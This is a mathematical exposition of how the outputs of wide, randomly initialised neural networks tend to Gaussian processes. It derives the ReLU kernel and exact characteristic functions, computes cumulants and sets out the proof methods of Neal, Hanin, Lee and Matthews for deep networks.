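# Methods for finding the output distribution of wide random neural networks: central limit theorems and integral transforms

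## What a random network outputs, and what the Gaussian-process limit says

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, its weights and biases. Training starts from random values of these parameters, so an untrained network is a random function, and its output at a given input varies from one initialisation to another. The output distribution is the probability distribution of that output over the random draw of the parameters. For a small network, it can have a spike at zero and heavy tails. As the hidden layers widen, it usually tends to a Gaussian, and the outputs at many inputs tend jointly to a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. When the mean is zero, as it is for most random networks, the process is determined by its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at inputs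 x and x′.

### The network and its random weights

A fully connected network takes an input x, a list of n₀ numbers, through L hidden layers to one or more outputs. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, defines it layer by layer. The first layer computes z^(1) = W^(1) x + b^(1), and every later layer computes

z^(ℓ+1) = W^(ℓ+1) σ(z^(ℓ)) + b^(ℓ+1), for ℓ = 1, …, L.

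W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and σ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A very common choice is ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The entries of z^(ℓ) are the pre-activations of layer ℓ, and z^(L+1) is the output. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, so the network has L + 1 weight matrices. Depth is sometimes defined as the number of weight matrices instead, which is one higher. The width n is the number of units in each hidden layer.

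Every weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance C_W/n, where n is the width of the layer that feeds it (n₀ for the first layer). Every bias is an independent Gaussian with variance C_b. A unit sums n terms, one for each unit in the layer below, and the variances of these terms add because the weights are independent with mean zero. The total variance would grow in proportion to n if the weights had variance 1, and shrink toward zero if they had variance 1/n². With variance C_W/n, it equals C_W times the average of σ(z)² over the layer below, whatever the width.

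Here the input is fixed and the weights are random, so the output distribution describes the whole ensemble of possible networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies a different problem, in which the weights are fixed and the input varies, so the answer depends on the particular network.

The simplest case worth studying is the example network. It has one hidden layer of n ReLU units, no biases, one input of unit length and standard Gaussian weights:

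f = n^(−1/2) Σ_j v_j √2 max(z_j, 0).

Because x has length one, the pre-activations z_j are independent standard Gaussians. For a standard Gaussian z, max(z, 0)² averages 1/2, and the factor √2, once squared, raises this to 1. So f has mean 0 and variance exactly 1 at every width, and only the shape of its distribution changes with n. The output f is exactly zero with probability 2^(−n), which is 1/2 for a single unit and 1/1,024 for n = 10, whereas a Gaussian variable is exactly zero with probability 0.

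Given the hidden layer, f is a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian. Its variance, S = (2/n) Σ_j max(z_j, 0)², changes between draws of the hidden layer, with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The output distribution is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which concentrate around 1 as n grows. According to *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a single output of a ReLU network of any depth, at a single input, is also a Gaussian with an independent random variance, and its distribution has a closed form. This makes the example network a good test case, since one can compare any approximation with the exact distribution.

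### Who needs the output distribution

Training a network starts from a draw of this distribution. If the initial outputs are very large, very small, or nearly the same for all inputs, gradient descent starts from a poor place. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that no single draw of the weights is preferred over another, so a theory of initialisation has to describe the whole ensemble of networks.

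Bayesian statisticians also need the output distribution. They put a prior on the weights and update it with data, but that prior is hard to interpret. Neal (1994) argued in *Priors for Infinite Networks* that the prior it implies over functions is what matters, and this is the output distribution. If it is a Gaussian process with covariance function K, prediction reduces to linear algebra. For training inputs X with targets t and observation noise of variance s², the mean prediction at a new input x is K(x, X)(K(X, X) + s²I)⁻¹t, which doesn't involve the weights.

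Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, compared Gaussian processes with trained networks on image classification. With 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, the Gaussian process for ReLU networks reached 98.75% test accuracy, and the best trained ReLU network reached 98.64%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the Gaussian process reached 55.66% and the network 53.13%. These comparisons cover only fully connected, trained networks. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, tested the prior more cleanly by comparing finite networks under full Bayesian inference with the matching Gaussian process. The two agreed closely on five of six datasets, all of them small because the inference takes a lot of computation.

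### Characteristic functions, cumulants and convergence

The characteristic function of a random variable X is φ(t) = E exp(itX), the Fourier transform of its distribution, and it determines that distribution. It is cos t for a fair coin that gives +1 or −1, and exp(−s²t²/2) for a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, which is useful here because a network's output is a sum.

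Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … are the coefficients in the expansion log φ(t) = Σ κ_m (it)^m/m!. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. For a Gaussian the logarithm is exactly quadratic, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes*. The higher cumulants therefore measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The fourth cumulant, κ₄, is −2 for the coin and 15/n for the example network.

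A sequence X_n converges in distribution to X if P(X_n ≤ a) tends to P(X ≤ a) at every point a where P(X ≤ a) has no jump. For example, the constants X_n = 1/n converge in distribution to X = 0. P(X_n ≤ 0) is 0 for every n while P(X ≤ 0) is 1, but P(X ≤ a) jumps at a = 0, so the definition excludes that point. Convergence in distribution describes the bulk of a distribution. A variable that equals n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise also converges in distribution to 0, but its mean is 1 for every n. A Gaussian limit alone therefore doesn't guarantee that moments converge, or determine how fast the probability of a very rare output approaches its Gaussian value.

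By Lévy's continuity theorem, if the characteristic functions of X_n converge at every t to a function that is continuous at t = 0, then that function is the characteristic function of some X, and X_n converges to X in distribution. For example, the sum of n fair coin flips with values ±1, divided by √n, has characteristic function cos(t/√n)^n. This tends to exp(−t²/2), so the scaled sum tends to a standard Gaussian, which is the central limit theorem for coins. Continuity at t = 0 rules out cases where probability escapes to infinity. Gaussians with mean 0 and variance n have characteristic functions exp(−nt²/2), which tend to 1 at t = 0 and to 0 everywhere else, so they have no limiting distribution. The output of a network without the 1/n in its weight variance would have no limiting distribution for the same reason.

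### The limit and its kernel

Hanin's theorem keeps the depth, the input dimension and the output dimension fixed and lets all the hidden widths tend to infinity. The network, as a random function, then converges in distribution to a Gaussian process with mean zero and independent, identically distributed output coordinates. Its kernel comes from a recursion through the layers:

K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[σ(z) σ(z′)],

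where (z, z′) is a pair of Gaussians with mean zero, variances K^(ℓ)(x, x) and K^(ℓ)(x′, x′), and covariance K^(ℓ)(x, x′). When the first-layer weights are Gaussian the recursion starts from K^(1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W x·x′/n₀. Three numbers per pair of inputs go into each step, and everything in it is deterministic.

The recursion can be derived from the finite network. Given the values in layer ℓ, the covariance between a next-layer unit's values at x and at x′ is C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j)σ(z′_j). This conditional covariance is random, but because the sum is averaged over n units, it converges to its expectation as n grows. With one hidden layer, the units are independent and the ordinary central limit theorem completes the proof. In deeper layers, the units are dependent at finite width, so a proof requires showing that the dependence is weak enough for the Gaussian limit to hold.

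The weights need not be Gaussian. Hanin requires only that they have mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments, and that the derivative of the activation function grow no faster than a polynomial. The limit still depends on the original distributions in two ways. The first layer sums over a fixed number n₀ of inputs, so widening the network does not average out the distribution of the first-layer weights, and the starting covariances K^(2) depend on it. The output bias is a single random number at any width, so if it is not Gaussian, the limit is not Gaussian either.

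### The ReLU kernel

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form. Take C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, the choice that preserves variance, and two inputs whose pre-activations have variance 1 and correlation ρ = cos θ. Write the Gaussian pair in polar coordinates as z = r cos φ and z′ = r cos(φ − θ), where φ is a uniformly random angle and r² has mean 2. Both values are positive only on an arc of length π − θ. Integrating the product cos φ cos(φ − θ) over that arc gives

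K(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π.

*Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009) introduced this function, called the arc-cosine kernel. At ρ = 1 it equals 1, so the variance stays at 1 through every layer. With C_W = 1, the variance would halve at each layer and fall below a thousandth after ten layers.

An input correlation of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, becomes 0.609 after one hidden layer, 0.684 after two and 0.738 after three. Orthogonal inputs, with ρ = 0, have correlation 1/π, about 0.318, after one layer. Each layer raises the correlation because K(ρ) equals ρ plus (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, which is positive at every angle above zero. The correlation between any two distinct inputs therefore approaches 1 with depth, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/L², where L is the number of layers.

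Lee and colleagues observed that a deep Gaussian process can tell inputs apart only through the difference between its kernel and the flat kernel at infinite depth. Once that difference falls below numerical precision, test accuracy drops to chance. They got their best results near the critical settings of C_W and C_b, where earlier theory predicted that very deep networks would be trainable.

### What a distributional claim has to specify

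"The output is Gaussian in the limit" can mean several things, with different proofs. The weakest version concerns one output at one input, as in the example network. In a stronger version, the outputs at any finite list of inputs tend to a multivariate normal vector with covariance matrix K. This is enough to make predictions on a given test set, but not to answer questions about the whole function, such as its maximum over a region.

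For example, let f_n be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero except for a continuous spike of height 1 and width 1/n at a uniformly random place. At any finite list of points, f_n tends to zero because the spike almost always misses them when n is large, but its maximum is 1 for every n. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, stress the same gap between convergence at finitely many points and convergence of the whole function for networks. Matthews and colleagues prove convergence for countable sets of inputs, so their result does not cover continuity or boundedness. Hanin's theorem gives convergence of the network as a continuous function on any closed and bounded region.

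If the example network has two outputs, f₁ and f₂, with independent output weights, the outputs are uncorrelated but not independent. Both use the same hidden layer, so they have the same random variance S, and when one is unusually large in magnitude, the other tends to be too. The correlation between f₁² and f₂² is 5/(2n + 15), which is one seventh at n = 10 and about 0.023 at n = 100. The outputs become independent only in the infinite-width limit. Hanin notes that Neal wrongly concluded in his thesis that the outputs are independent because the weights leading into them are.

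A claim must also state which quantities stay fixed as n grows. In the standard limit these are the depth, the input and output dimensions, and the set of inputs. Depth needs the most care. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies the mean square of the random variance by 1 + 5/n, so the output of a network as deep as it is wide does not approach a Gaussian. The number of inputs also matters. Helias and colleagues derive the limit for a finite training set and need a different theory when the set grows in proportion to the width.

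### From one hidden layer to many

Neal established the Gaussian-process limit for one hidden layer in 1994, and found that weights from heavy-tailed stable distributions behave quite differently. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams called Neal's result an existence proof because it did not give the kernel, and derived closed-form kernels for two activation functions, the error function and a Gaussian bump. He also ran an early check at finite width, comparing the predictions of a one-input network with those of its Gaussian process. The network generally needed hundreds of hidden units to perform similarly, though ten were enough for some samples.

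The limit for deep networks was proved more than two decades after the one for shallow networks. Cho and Saul had composed their kernels to imitate many layers and reached the right recursion, but by an argument that Matthews and colleagues regard as erroneous. Two papers at the same 2018 conference then treated the deep case directly. Lee and colleagues let the widths go to infinity one layer after another, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. Matthews and colleagues let all the layers grow together, which is closer to a real network. Their conference version needed ReLU and particular growth rates, and the longer version removed both restrictions. Hanin's 2021 proof extended the deep result to general weight distributions. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives rates of convergence for general weights, and *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor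 Programs* (2026) gives them for recurrent and other architectures.

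## Deriving the limit for one hidden layer with characteristic functions

For one hidden layer, the ordinary central limit theorem is enough to prove the Gaussian limit. Doing the same calculation with characteristic functions also gives the exact output distribution of the example network at every width.

### Neal's argument

Take a network with one output, no biases and hidden units h_j(x) = σ(w_j·x), so that f(x) = n^(−1/2) Σ_j v_j h_j(x). The output weights v_j have mean 0 and variance 1, and the factor n^(−1/2) replaces the variance 1/n of the general definition. Choose any k inputs x₁, …, x_k and collect the contributions of unit j in a vector:

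Y_j = (v_j h_j(x₁), …, v_j h_j(x_k)).

The entries of Y_j are dependent because they share the weights v_j and w_j, but the vectors Y₁, …, Y_n are independent and identically distributed, since each unit has its own weights. The vector of k outputs is the normalised sum n^(−1/2) Σ_j Y_j. Each entry of Y_j has mean zero because v_j does, and the covariance between entries a and b is E[h(x_a)h(x_b)], the kernel K(x_a, x_b). By the multivariate central limit theorem, the outputs tend jointly to a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix K.

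The characteristic function shows why. For a vector t = (t₁, …, t_k), finite variances give

E exp(i t·Y_j/√n) = 1 − tᵀKt/(2n) + a remainder that vanishes faster than 1/n.

Because the terms are independent, the characteristic function of their sum is the nth power of this expression, which tends to exp(−tᵀKt/2). By Lévy's continuity theorem, the sum therefore converges in distribution to N(0, K). The same limit also follows from the Cramér–Wold theorem, which *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) uses for convolutional networks. Under this theorem, a sequence of random vectors converges in distribution if and only if every fixed linear combination of its entries does, so the one-dimensional central limit theorem is enough.

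The argument needs E[h(x)²] to be finite, which holds for any bounded activation function, such as tanh. For unbounded ones, *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives a sufficient condition: z is Gaussian and the activation grows no faster than some power of |z|. ReLU meets the growth condition because it grows linearly.

The limit also determines how rough the random functions are. Neal's talk slides, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), contrast smooth hidden units with step functions. For two inputs a small distance δ apart, the correlation between the outputs is below 1 by an amount of order δ² for smooth units and of order δ for step units. Step units therefore produce functions that look locally like Brownian motion. ReLU has a kink but no jump, and its kernel behaves like that of a smooth unit. For a small angle θ between the inputs,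 the ReLU kernel is 1 − θ²/2 to leading order, while the step kernel is 1 − θ/π.

### The exact characteristic function of the ReLU network

For the example network at its single input, one unit contributes Y = v√2 max(z, 0), where v and z are independent standard Gaussians. Computing the characteristic function of Y at s requires two averages, one over v and one over z.

Average over v with z held fixed. Y is then Gaussian with variance 2 max(z, 0)², so the result is exp(−s² max(z, 0)²).

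Then average over z. With probability 1/2, z is negative, the unit is inactive and the exponential equals 1. Otherwise the average is the Gaussian integral

E exp(−s²z²) = (2π)^(−1/2) ∫ exp(−(1 + 2s²)z²/2) dz = (1 + 2s²)^(−1/2).

The sign of z is independent of z², so restricting to positive z leaves this value unchanged. One unit therefore has characteristic function 1/2 + (1/2)(1 + 2s²)^(−1/2). Setting s = t/√n and taking the nth power gives the whole network:

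φ(t) = [1/2 + (1/2)(1 + 2t²/n)^(−1/2)]^n.

This formula is exact. As t grows, φ(t) tends to 2^(−n), the probability that every unit is inactive and the output is zero.

To find the limit, write u = 2t²/n and expand (1 + u)^(−1/2) = 1 − u/2 + 3u²/8 − …. The bracket becomes 1 − u/4 + 3u²/16 − …, and its logarithm is −u/4 + 5u²/32 − 11u³/96 + …. Multiplying by n and substituting for u gives

log φ(t) = −t²/2 + (5/8)t⁴/n − (11/12)t⁶/n² + ….

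The series in u converges only for |u| < 1, that is, for n > 2t². Any fixed t satisfies this condition once n is large enough, and Lévy's theorem requires only convergence at each fixed t. As n grows, every term after the first vanishes, so φ(t) tends to exp(−t²/2) and the output tends to a standard Gaussian.

The same series gives the cumulants. The coefficient of t⁴ in log φ is κ₄/24, so κ₄ = 15/n. The coefficient of t⁶ is −κ₆/720, so κ₆ = 660/n². With variance 1, the kurtosis E f⁴/(E f²)² is 3 + κ₄ = 3 + 15/n, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Halverson derives the general pattern for a network that is a sum of n independent units: the cumulant of order 2m shrinks as n^(−(m−1)). The fourth cumulant therefore gives the leading correction to the Gaussian, which is where Edgeworth expansions start.

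The characteristic function also has a singularity at u = −1, which corresponds to t = ±i√(n/2). As a result, E exp(sf) is finite only for |s| < √(n/2), whereas for a Gaussian it is finite for every s. At every finite width, the tails of f therefore decay exponentially rather than like exp(−f²/2). This difference cannot be seen from convergence at each fixed t, because the singularity moves to infinity as n grows.

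### The linear network beside it

Removing the ReLU gives a network that computes n^(−1/2) Σ_j v_j z_j. Averaging exp(is v_j z_j) over v_j gives exp(−s²z_j²/2), and averaging that over z_j gives (1 + s²)^(−1/2). Setting s = t/√n and multiplying the n factors gives the output's characteristic function, (1 + t²/n)^(−n/2). Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, give this formula for any number of outputs and any weight variances. They also note that, for even n, a single output is a sum of n/2 independent Laplace variables, whose densities decay exponentially on both sides of zero. With two hidden units, the output is therefore exactly Laplace. The logarithm of the characteristic function is −(n/2) log(1 + t²/n) = −t²/2 + t⁴/(4n) − …, so the fourth cumulant is κ₄ = 6/n.

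| | ReLU | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic function of one unit | 1/2 + (1/2)(1 + 2s²)^(−1/2) | (1 + s²)^(−1/2) |
| Fourth cumulant | 15/n | 6/n |
| Sixth cumulant | 660/n² | 120/n² |
| Kurtosis at n = 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Kurtosis at n = 100 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| φ(1) at n = 10 (Gaussian: 0.607) | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| φ(1) at n = 100 (Gaussian: 0.607) | 0.610 | 0.608 |

A ReLU network thus needs two and a half times the width of a linear one to reach the same kurtosis. The binomial theorem explains the factor. Expanding the nth power in the ReLU formula gives

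φ(t) = Σ_k C(n, k) 2^(−n) (1 + 2t²/n)^(−k/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Each unit is active with probability 1/2, and the term for k is the characteristic function of a linear network made of k active units. For n = 2, the output is exactly zero with probability 1/4, comes from one active unit with probability 1/2, and follows a Laplace distribution with probability 1/4. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan proved that such a mixture describes ReLU networks of any depth, and Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, reached the same result independently. To obtain the densities, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan invert the characteristic functions, while Noci and colleagues integrate out the hidden layers one at a time. A later section derives these densities.

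Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan remark that the number k of active units is close to n/2 in a wide network, so a ReLU network resembles a linear network of half the width. That linear network has a fourth cumulant of 12/n, while the ReLU network has 15/n. The remaining 3/n comes from the randomness of k, since the variance of the output given k is 2k/n, which has variance 1/n. In their approximate density for wide networks, the non-Gaussian correction for ReLU is five times the linear one. Their exact moment formula gives fourth cumulants of 15/n for ReLU and 6/n for linear networks with one hidden layer, so the factor should be 5/2.

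Changing the weight distribution leaves the Gaussian limit the same but changes the leading correction to it, which comes from the fourth cumulant. Halverson's formula for this cumulant is κ₄ = (E[v⁴]E[h⁴] − 3)/n when the output weight v and the hidden unit's output h both have mean square 1. For ReLU units with the factor √2, E[h⁴] = 6. Gaussian output weights have E[v⁴] = 3, so κ₄ = 15/n, while output weights of ±1 have E[v⁴] = 1, so κ₄ = 3/n.

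### Two outputs that share a hidden layer

If the example network has two outputs, f₁ and f₂, with independent sets of output weights, averaging over both sets gives exp(−(s₁² + s₂²) max(z, 0)²) for each unit. This is the earlier expression with s² replaced by s₁² + s₂², so the joint characteristic function is φ(√(t₁² + t₂²)), with the same φ as before.

If the outputs were independent, this would equal φ(t₁)φ(t₂) for all t₁ and t₂. Only Gaussian characteristic functions, exp(−ct²), have that property, so the outputs are dependent at every finite width. More simply, both outputs are zero whenever all the hidden units are inactive, which happens with probability 2^(−n), whereas two independent outputs would both be zero with probability 4^(−n).

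The size of the dependence comes from the same expansion. Subtracting log φ(t₁) + log φ(t₂) from the logarithm of the joint function leaves

(5/(8n)) [(t₁² + t₂²)² − t₁⁴ − t₂⁴] = (5/(4n)) t₁²t₂²

at leading order. There is no t₁t₂ term, so the outputs are uncorrelated. The t₁²t₂² term gives a joint fourth cumulant of 5/n, and since the outputs are uncorrelated, this equals the covariance of f₁² and f₂². It also equals the variance of S, the conditional variance that both outputs share. As n grows the joint function tends to exp(−t₁²/2) exp(−t₂²/2), and the outputs become independent.

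Neal's thesis took the outputs to be independent at finite width, an error that Hanin corrects. The correction does not affect the Gaussian limit for a single output, but a proof for several outputs must also show that they become independent in the limit. Given the hidden layer, the outputs are independent, and without that conditioning they depend on each other only through S. By the law of large numbers, S tends to its mean, which removes the shared randomness. Hanin's proof for deep networks uses the same two steps at every layer.

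In *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) showed that the probability that both f₁ ≥ a and f₂ ≥ b is at least the product of the separate probabilities when a and b have the same sign, and at most the product when the signs differ. In the example network, a large S makes both outputs more likely to exceed a positive threshold and less likely to exceed a negative one.

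They also proved that Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, two standard measures of rank correlation, are zero for these units. Ordinary and rank correlations will therefore not detect the dependence between simulated outputs, but comparing their squares or absolute values can. They simulated ReLU networks with two to four hidden layers of 2, 5 or 10 units, using 100,000 draws for each network. The simulations reproduced the sign pattern, and the dependence weakened as the width grew.

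The accuracy of the Gaussian approximation also depends on the number of outputs, m. The average of the squared outputs estimates S with a relative error of about √(2/m), while S itself varies by about √(5/n). If m is as large as n, a single draw of the outputs is enough to detect that S differs from 1, and independent standard Gaussians approximate the outputs poorly however large n is. The limit theorem excludes this case by holding m fixed as n grows.

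### Where the argument fails

Neal's argument fails if a unit's contribution has infinite variance, as with Cauchy output weights. The first non-constant term in the unit's characteristic function is then proportional to |s| instead of s², so the factor n^(−1/2) is too large for the sum to converge. With the right scaling, the limit is a stable law, which a later section covers.

An output bias with a fixed non-Gaussian distribution makes the limit non-Gaussian even though the central limit theorem still holds for the sum over hidden units. Adding a bias b, independent of the weights, to the example network changes the characteristic function of the output to φ_b(t)φ(t), which tends to φ_b(t) exp(−t²/2). This is a Gaussian characteristic function only if φ_b is one. If b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the limit is cos(t) exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of an equal mixture of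 two unit-variance Gaussians centred at +1 and −1. This mixture has variance 2 and kurtosis 2.5, so the output does not become Gaussian as the width grows.

Hanin avoids the problem by making the biases Gaussian. He notes that their variance could instead shrink as the width grows, as the variance of the weights does. If only the hidden-layer biases are non-Gaussian, the limit is still Gaussian because these biases pass through the activation function before the sum over units, but its kernel depends on their higher moments as well as their variance.

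### What the argument leaves open

For one hidden layer, the argument gives the joint limit distribution at any finite list of inputs, including its covariance matrix, but it does not give a rate of convergence. At fixed t, the exact characteristic function differs from the Gaussian one by about (5/8)t⁴exp(−t²/2)/n, but Lévy's theorem does not turn this difference into a bound on the error in a probability.

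Convergence of the whole function also requires a bound, independent of width, on how much f can change between nearby inputs. Given the hidden weights, f(x) − f(x′) is Gaussian. For ReLU units, its variance is at most (2/n) Σ_j (w_j·(x − x′))², because max(z, 0) never changes by more than z does. Averaging over the hidden weights shows that, for every p ≥ 2, E|f(x) − f(x′)|^p is at most a constant times |x − x′|^p, and the constant does not depend on n. When p is larger than the input dimension, Kolmogorov's continuity criterion then rules out spikes that become narrower as the network widens.

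*Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (2021) follows the same order for deep networks. It applies Lévy's theorem at finitely many inputs, then uses a continuity argument that assumes the activation function has bounded slope. For one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input, *Functional second-order Gaussian Poincaré inequalities* (2025) proves a central limit theorem for the whole function, with a rate of convergence.

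Extending the derivation to deeper networks is harder. In a network with two hidden layers, the second-layer units are dependent in the same way as f₁ and f₂, so the characteristic function of the output is no longer an nth power.

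## Extending the central limit theorem to deep networks

Adding a second hidden layer to the example network gives

f = n^(−1/2) Σ_j v_j √2 max(z_j^(2), 0), where z_j^(2) = n^(−1/2) Σ_k w_jk √2 max(z_k^(1), 0).

The output is still a sum of n terms with mean zero, but the terms are no longer independent because the second-layer units share the first layer, just as the outputs f₁ and f₂ shared their hidden layer. Given the first layer, the second-layer units are independent Gaussians with a common variance S₁ = (2/n) Σ_k max(z_k^(1), 0)².

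The classical central limit theorem requires independent terms; uncorrelated terms are not enough. Let X_j = A v_j, where the v_j are independent standard Gaussians and A is a single random factor, equal to 0 or √2 with probability 1/2 each. The X_j are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The normalised sum of n of them is A times a standard Gaussian for every n, so it equals zero half the time and never becomes Gaussian. The second layer has the same structure, with √S₁ in place of A, but S₁ tends to 1 as the first layer widens, while A stays random.

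### Hanin's proof

Hanin first assumes that all weights after the first layer are Gaussian, and removes the assumption at the end. Fix a finite list of inputs and m outputs. Given the last hidden layer, the m outputs are independent Gaussian vectors, with one entry per input. Their common covariance matrix is the conditional covariance introduced with the kernel:

S(x, x′) = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ_j σ(z_j(x)) σ(z_j(x′)).

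Averaging the Gaussian characteristic function over the hidden layers gives

φ(t₁, …, t_m) = E exp(−½ Σ_i t_iᵀ S t_i),

where t_i has one entry per input. The formula is exact at every width, so the randomness of S is the only source of non-Gaussian behaviour. Suppose that S tends in probability to the fixed matrix K. The exponential is continuous in S and lies between 0 and 1, so its expectation tends to exp(−½ Σ_i t_iᵀ K t_i). Lévy's theorem then gives the Gaussian limit, and because this expression is a product over i, the outputs are independent in the limit.

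The remaining task is to prove that S concentrates around K. Each entry of S is, up to constants, an average over the units of a layer. Hanin studies all averages of the form

O = (1/n) Σ_j g(z_j),

where z_j lists the pre-activations of unit j at the chosen inputs and g grows no faster than a polynomial. He calls them collective observables, and proves by induction through the layers that the mean of O converges and its variance tends to zero.

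In the first layer, each unit has its own weights and bias, so the units are independent and the ordinary law of large numbers applies. In a later layer, the variance splits into two parts:

Var O = (1/n) Var g(z₁) + (1 − 1/n) Cov(g(z₁), g(z₂)).

The first part vanishes as n grows because Var g(z₁) stays bounded. For the second part, we condition on the previous layer. Units 1 and 2 are then independent with the same distribution, so the covariance of g(z₁) and g(z₂) equals the variance of the conditional mean of g(z₁). This conditional mean depends on the previous layer only through that layer's conditional covariance, which is nearly constant by the induction hypothesis. The variance of the conditional mean therefore tends to zero. The polynomial bound on g ensures that rare draws with a very large conditional covariance do not prevent these expectations from converging.

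Both parts can be computed exactly for the ReLU network with two hidden layers. Let S₂ = (2/n) Σ_j max(z_j^(2), 0)² be the conditional variance of the output. The variances of individual units contribute (5 + 30/n)/n to the variance of S₂, and the covariances between units contribute (1 − 1/n)(5/n), for a total of 10/n + 25/n². The two contributions are about equal because there are about n² ordered pairs of units, each with a covariance of 5/n. The total is 0.1025 at n = 100 and about 0.001 at n = 10,000, so the law of large numbers still holds, but the variance is about twice what independent units would give.

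The kernel recursion follows from the same formula. At any width, the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ equals the mean of S(x, x′), which is C_b + C_W E[σ(z₁(x)) σ(z₁(x′))]. By the induction, the pair (z₁(x), z₁(x′)) tends to a Gaussian with covariance K^(L), so the covariance of the outputs tends to K^(L+1).

This proves convergence at finitely many inputs. Hanin extends it to the whole function on a closed and bounded region by showing that, for every ε > 0, some constant independent of the widths bounds the size and slope of the network's output throughout the region with probability at least 1 − ε. The narrow spikes described earlier violate this bound because their slopes grow with n.

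### The order of limits

In a network with several hidden layers, the infinite-width limit can be taken in more than one way. In a sequential limit, n₁ goes to infinity while the other widths stay fixed, then n₂ does, and so on. In a simultaneous limit, all the widths grow together, for example with n₁ = n₂ = n. The choice of limit can change the result. The fraction a/(a + b), for instance, tends to 1 if a goes to infinity first and to 0 if b does, but it equals 1/2 if they grow together with a = b.

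Lee and colleagues take the sequential limit. Once n₁ is infinite, S₁ equals its mean, the second-layer units are exactly independent Gaussians, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to the third layer as n₂ grows. This makes the kernel easy to derive, but real networks have finite layers of comparable size.

The sequential argument is not enough to prove the simultaneous limit. If n₂ stays fixed while n₁ grows, the whole second layer tends to a vector of independent Gaussians. If n₁ = n₂ = n, any fixed number of units still become independent Gaussians as n grows, but the whole layer does not, because a single draw of it is enough to detect that S₁ differs from 1. The same is true of the outputs of a network with as many outputs as hidden units. The output of the deep network still has a Gaussian limit because it depends on the layer through averages, and Hanin's variance formula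 for averages involves only two units at a time.

For fully connected networks of fixed depth, both limits give the same Gaussian process, so the kernel that Lee and colleagues derived is correct. But the sequential limit loses the leading finite-width correction, and Hanin objects to it partly for that reason. With two hidden ReLU layers, the variance of S₂ is 5/n₁ + 5/n₂ to leading order. Sending n₁ to infinity first leaves only 5/n₂, half the true value when the layers have equal width. The order also changes the limit when the depth grows along with the width, which a later section covers.

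In an appendix, Lee and colleagues also give a derivation for Gaussian weights that does not depend on the order in which the layer widths go to infinity. The averages that determine the conditional covariances form a chain, in which each average depends on the earlier layers only through the previous average. At finite width n, each step is random with a variance of order 1/n, and at infinite width it becomes the deterministic kernel recursion. Hanin's proof uses essentially the same mechanism, and he credits their paper with the key observation that the units in a layer are independent given the previous layer.

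### Exchangeable terms

Matthews and colleagues handle the simultaneous limit with a different central limit theorem, one for exchangeable sequences. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The units of a hidden layer are exchangeable because their weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence is independent and identically distributed given some shared random information, which here is the previous layer. Matthews and colleagues make the sequence infinite by adding units to every layer without connecting them to the next layer, which leaves the output unchanged.

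The Cramér–Wold theorem reduces the problem to a single weighted sum of outputs, n^(−1/2) Σ_j X_j. Matthews and colleagues then adapt a 1958 theorem by Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher. If the variance of X₁ tends to s², the sum tends to a Gaussian with variance s² under three conditions:

- E[X₁X₂] = 0
- E[X₁²X₂²] tends to s⁴
- E|X₁|³/√n tends to 0.

The condition on squares excludes shared random scales. In the example with the factor A, E[X₁²X₂²] = E[A⁴] = 2 instead of 1, so the theorem does not apply. For the output of the two-layer ReLU network, E[X₁²X₂²] = E[S₁²] = 1 + 5/n, which tends to 1. In this network the X_j are independent given S₁, so the condition requires the variance of S₁ to tend to zero, as in Hanin's proof. The third moment of |X₁| stays near 3.6, so the last condition holds too.

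Most of the proof consists of verifying the moment conditions layer by layer. Matthews and colleagues do this for Gaussian weights and activation functions that grow at most linearly. Hanin considers these restrictions unnatural and attributes them to technical complications in the exchangeability argument. *Beyond IID weights* (2023) extends the method to some dependent weights, using the same theorem to prove the Gaussian limit for networks with sparse or low-rank weight matrices.

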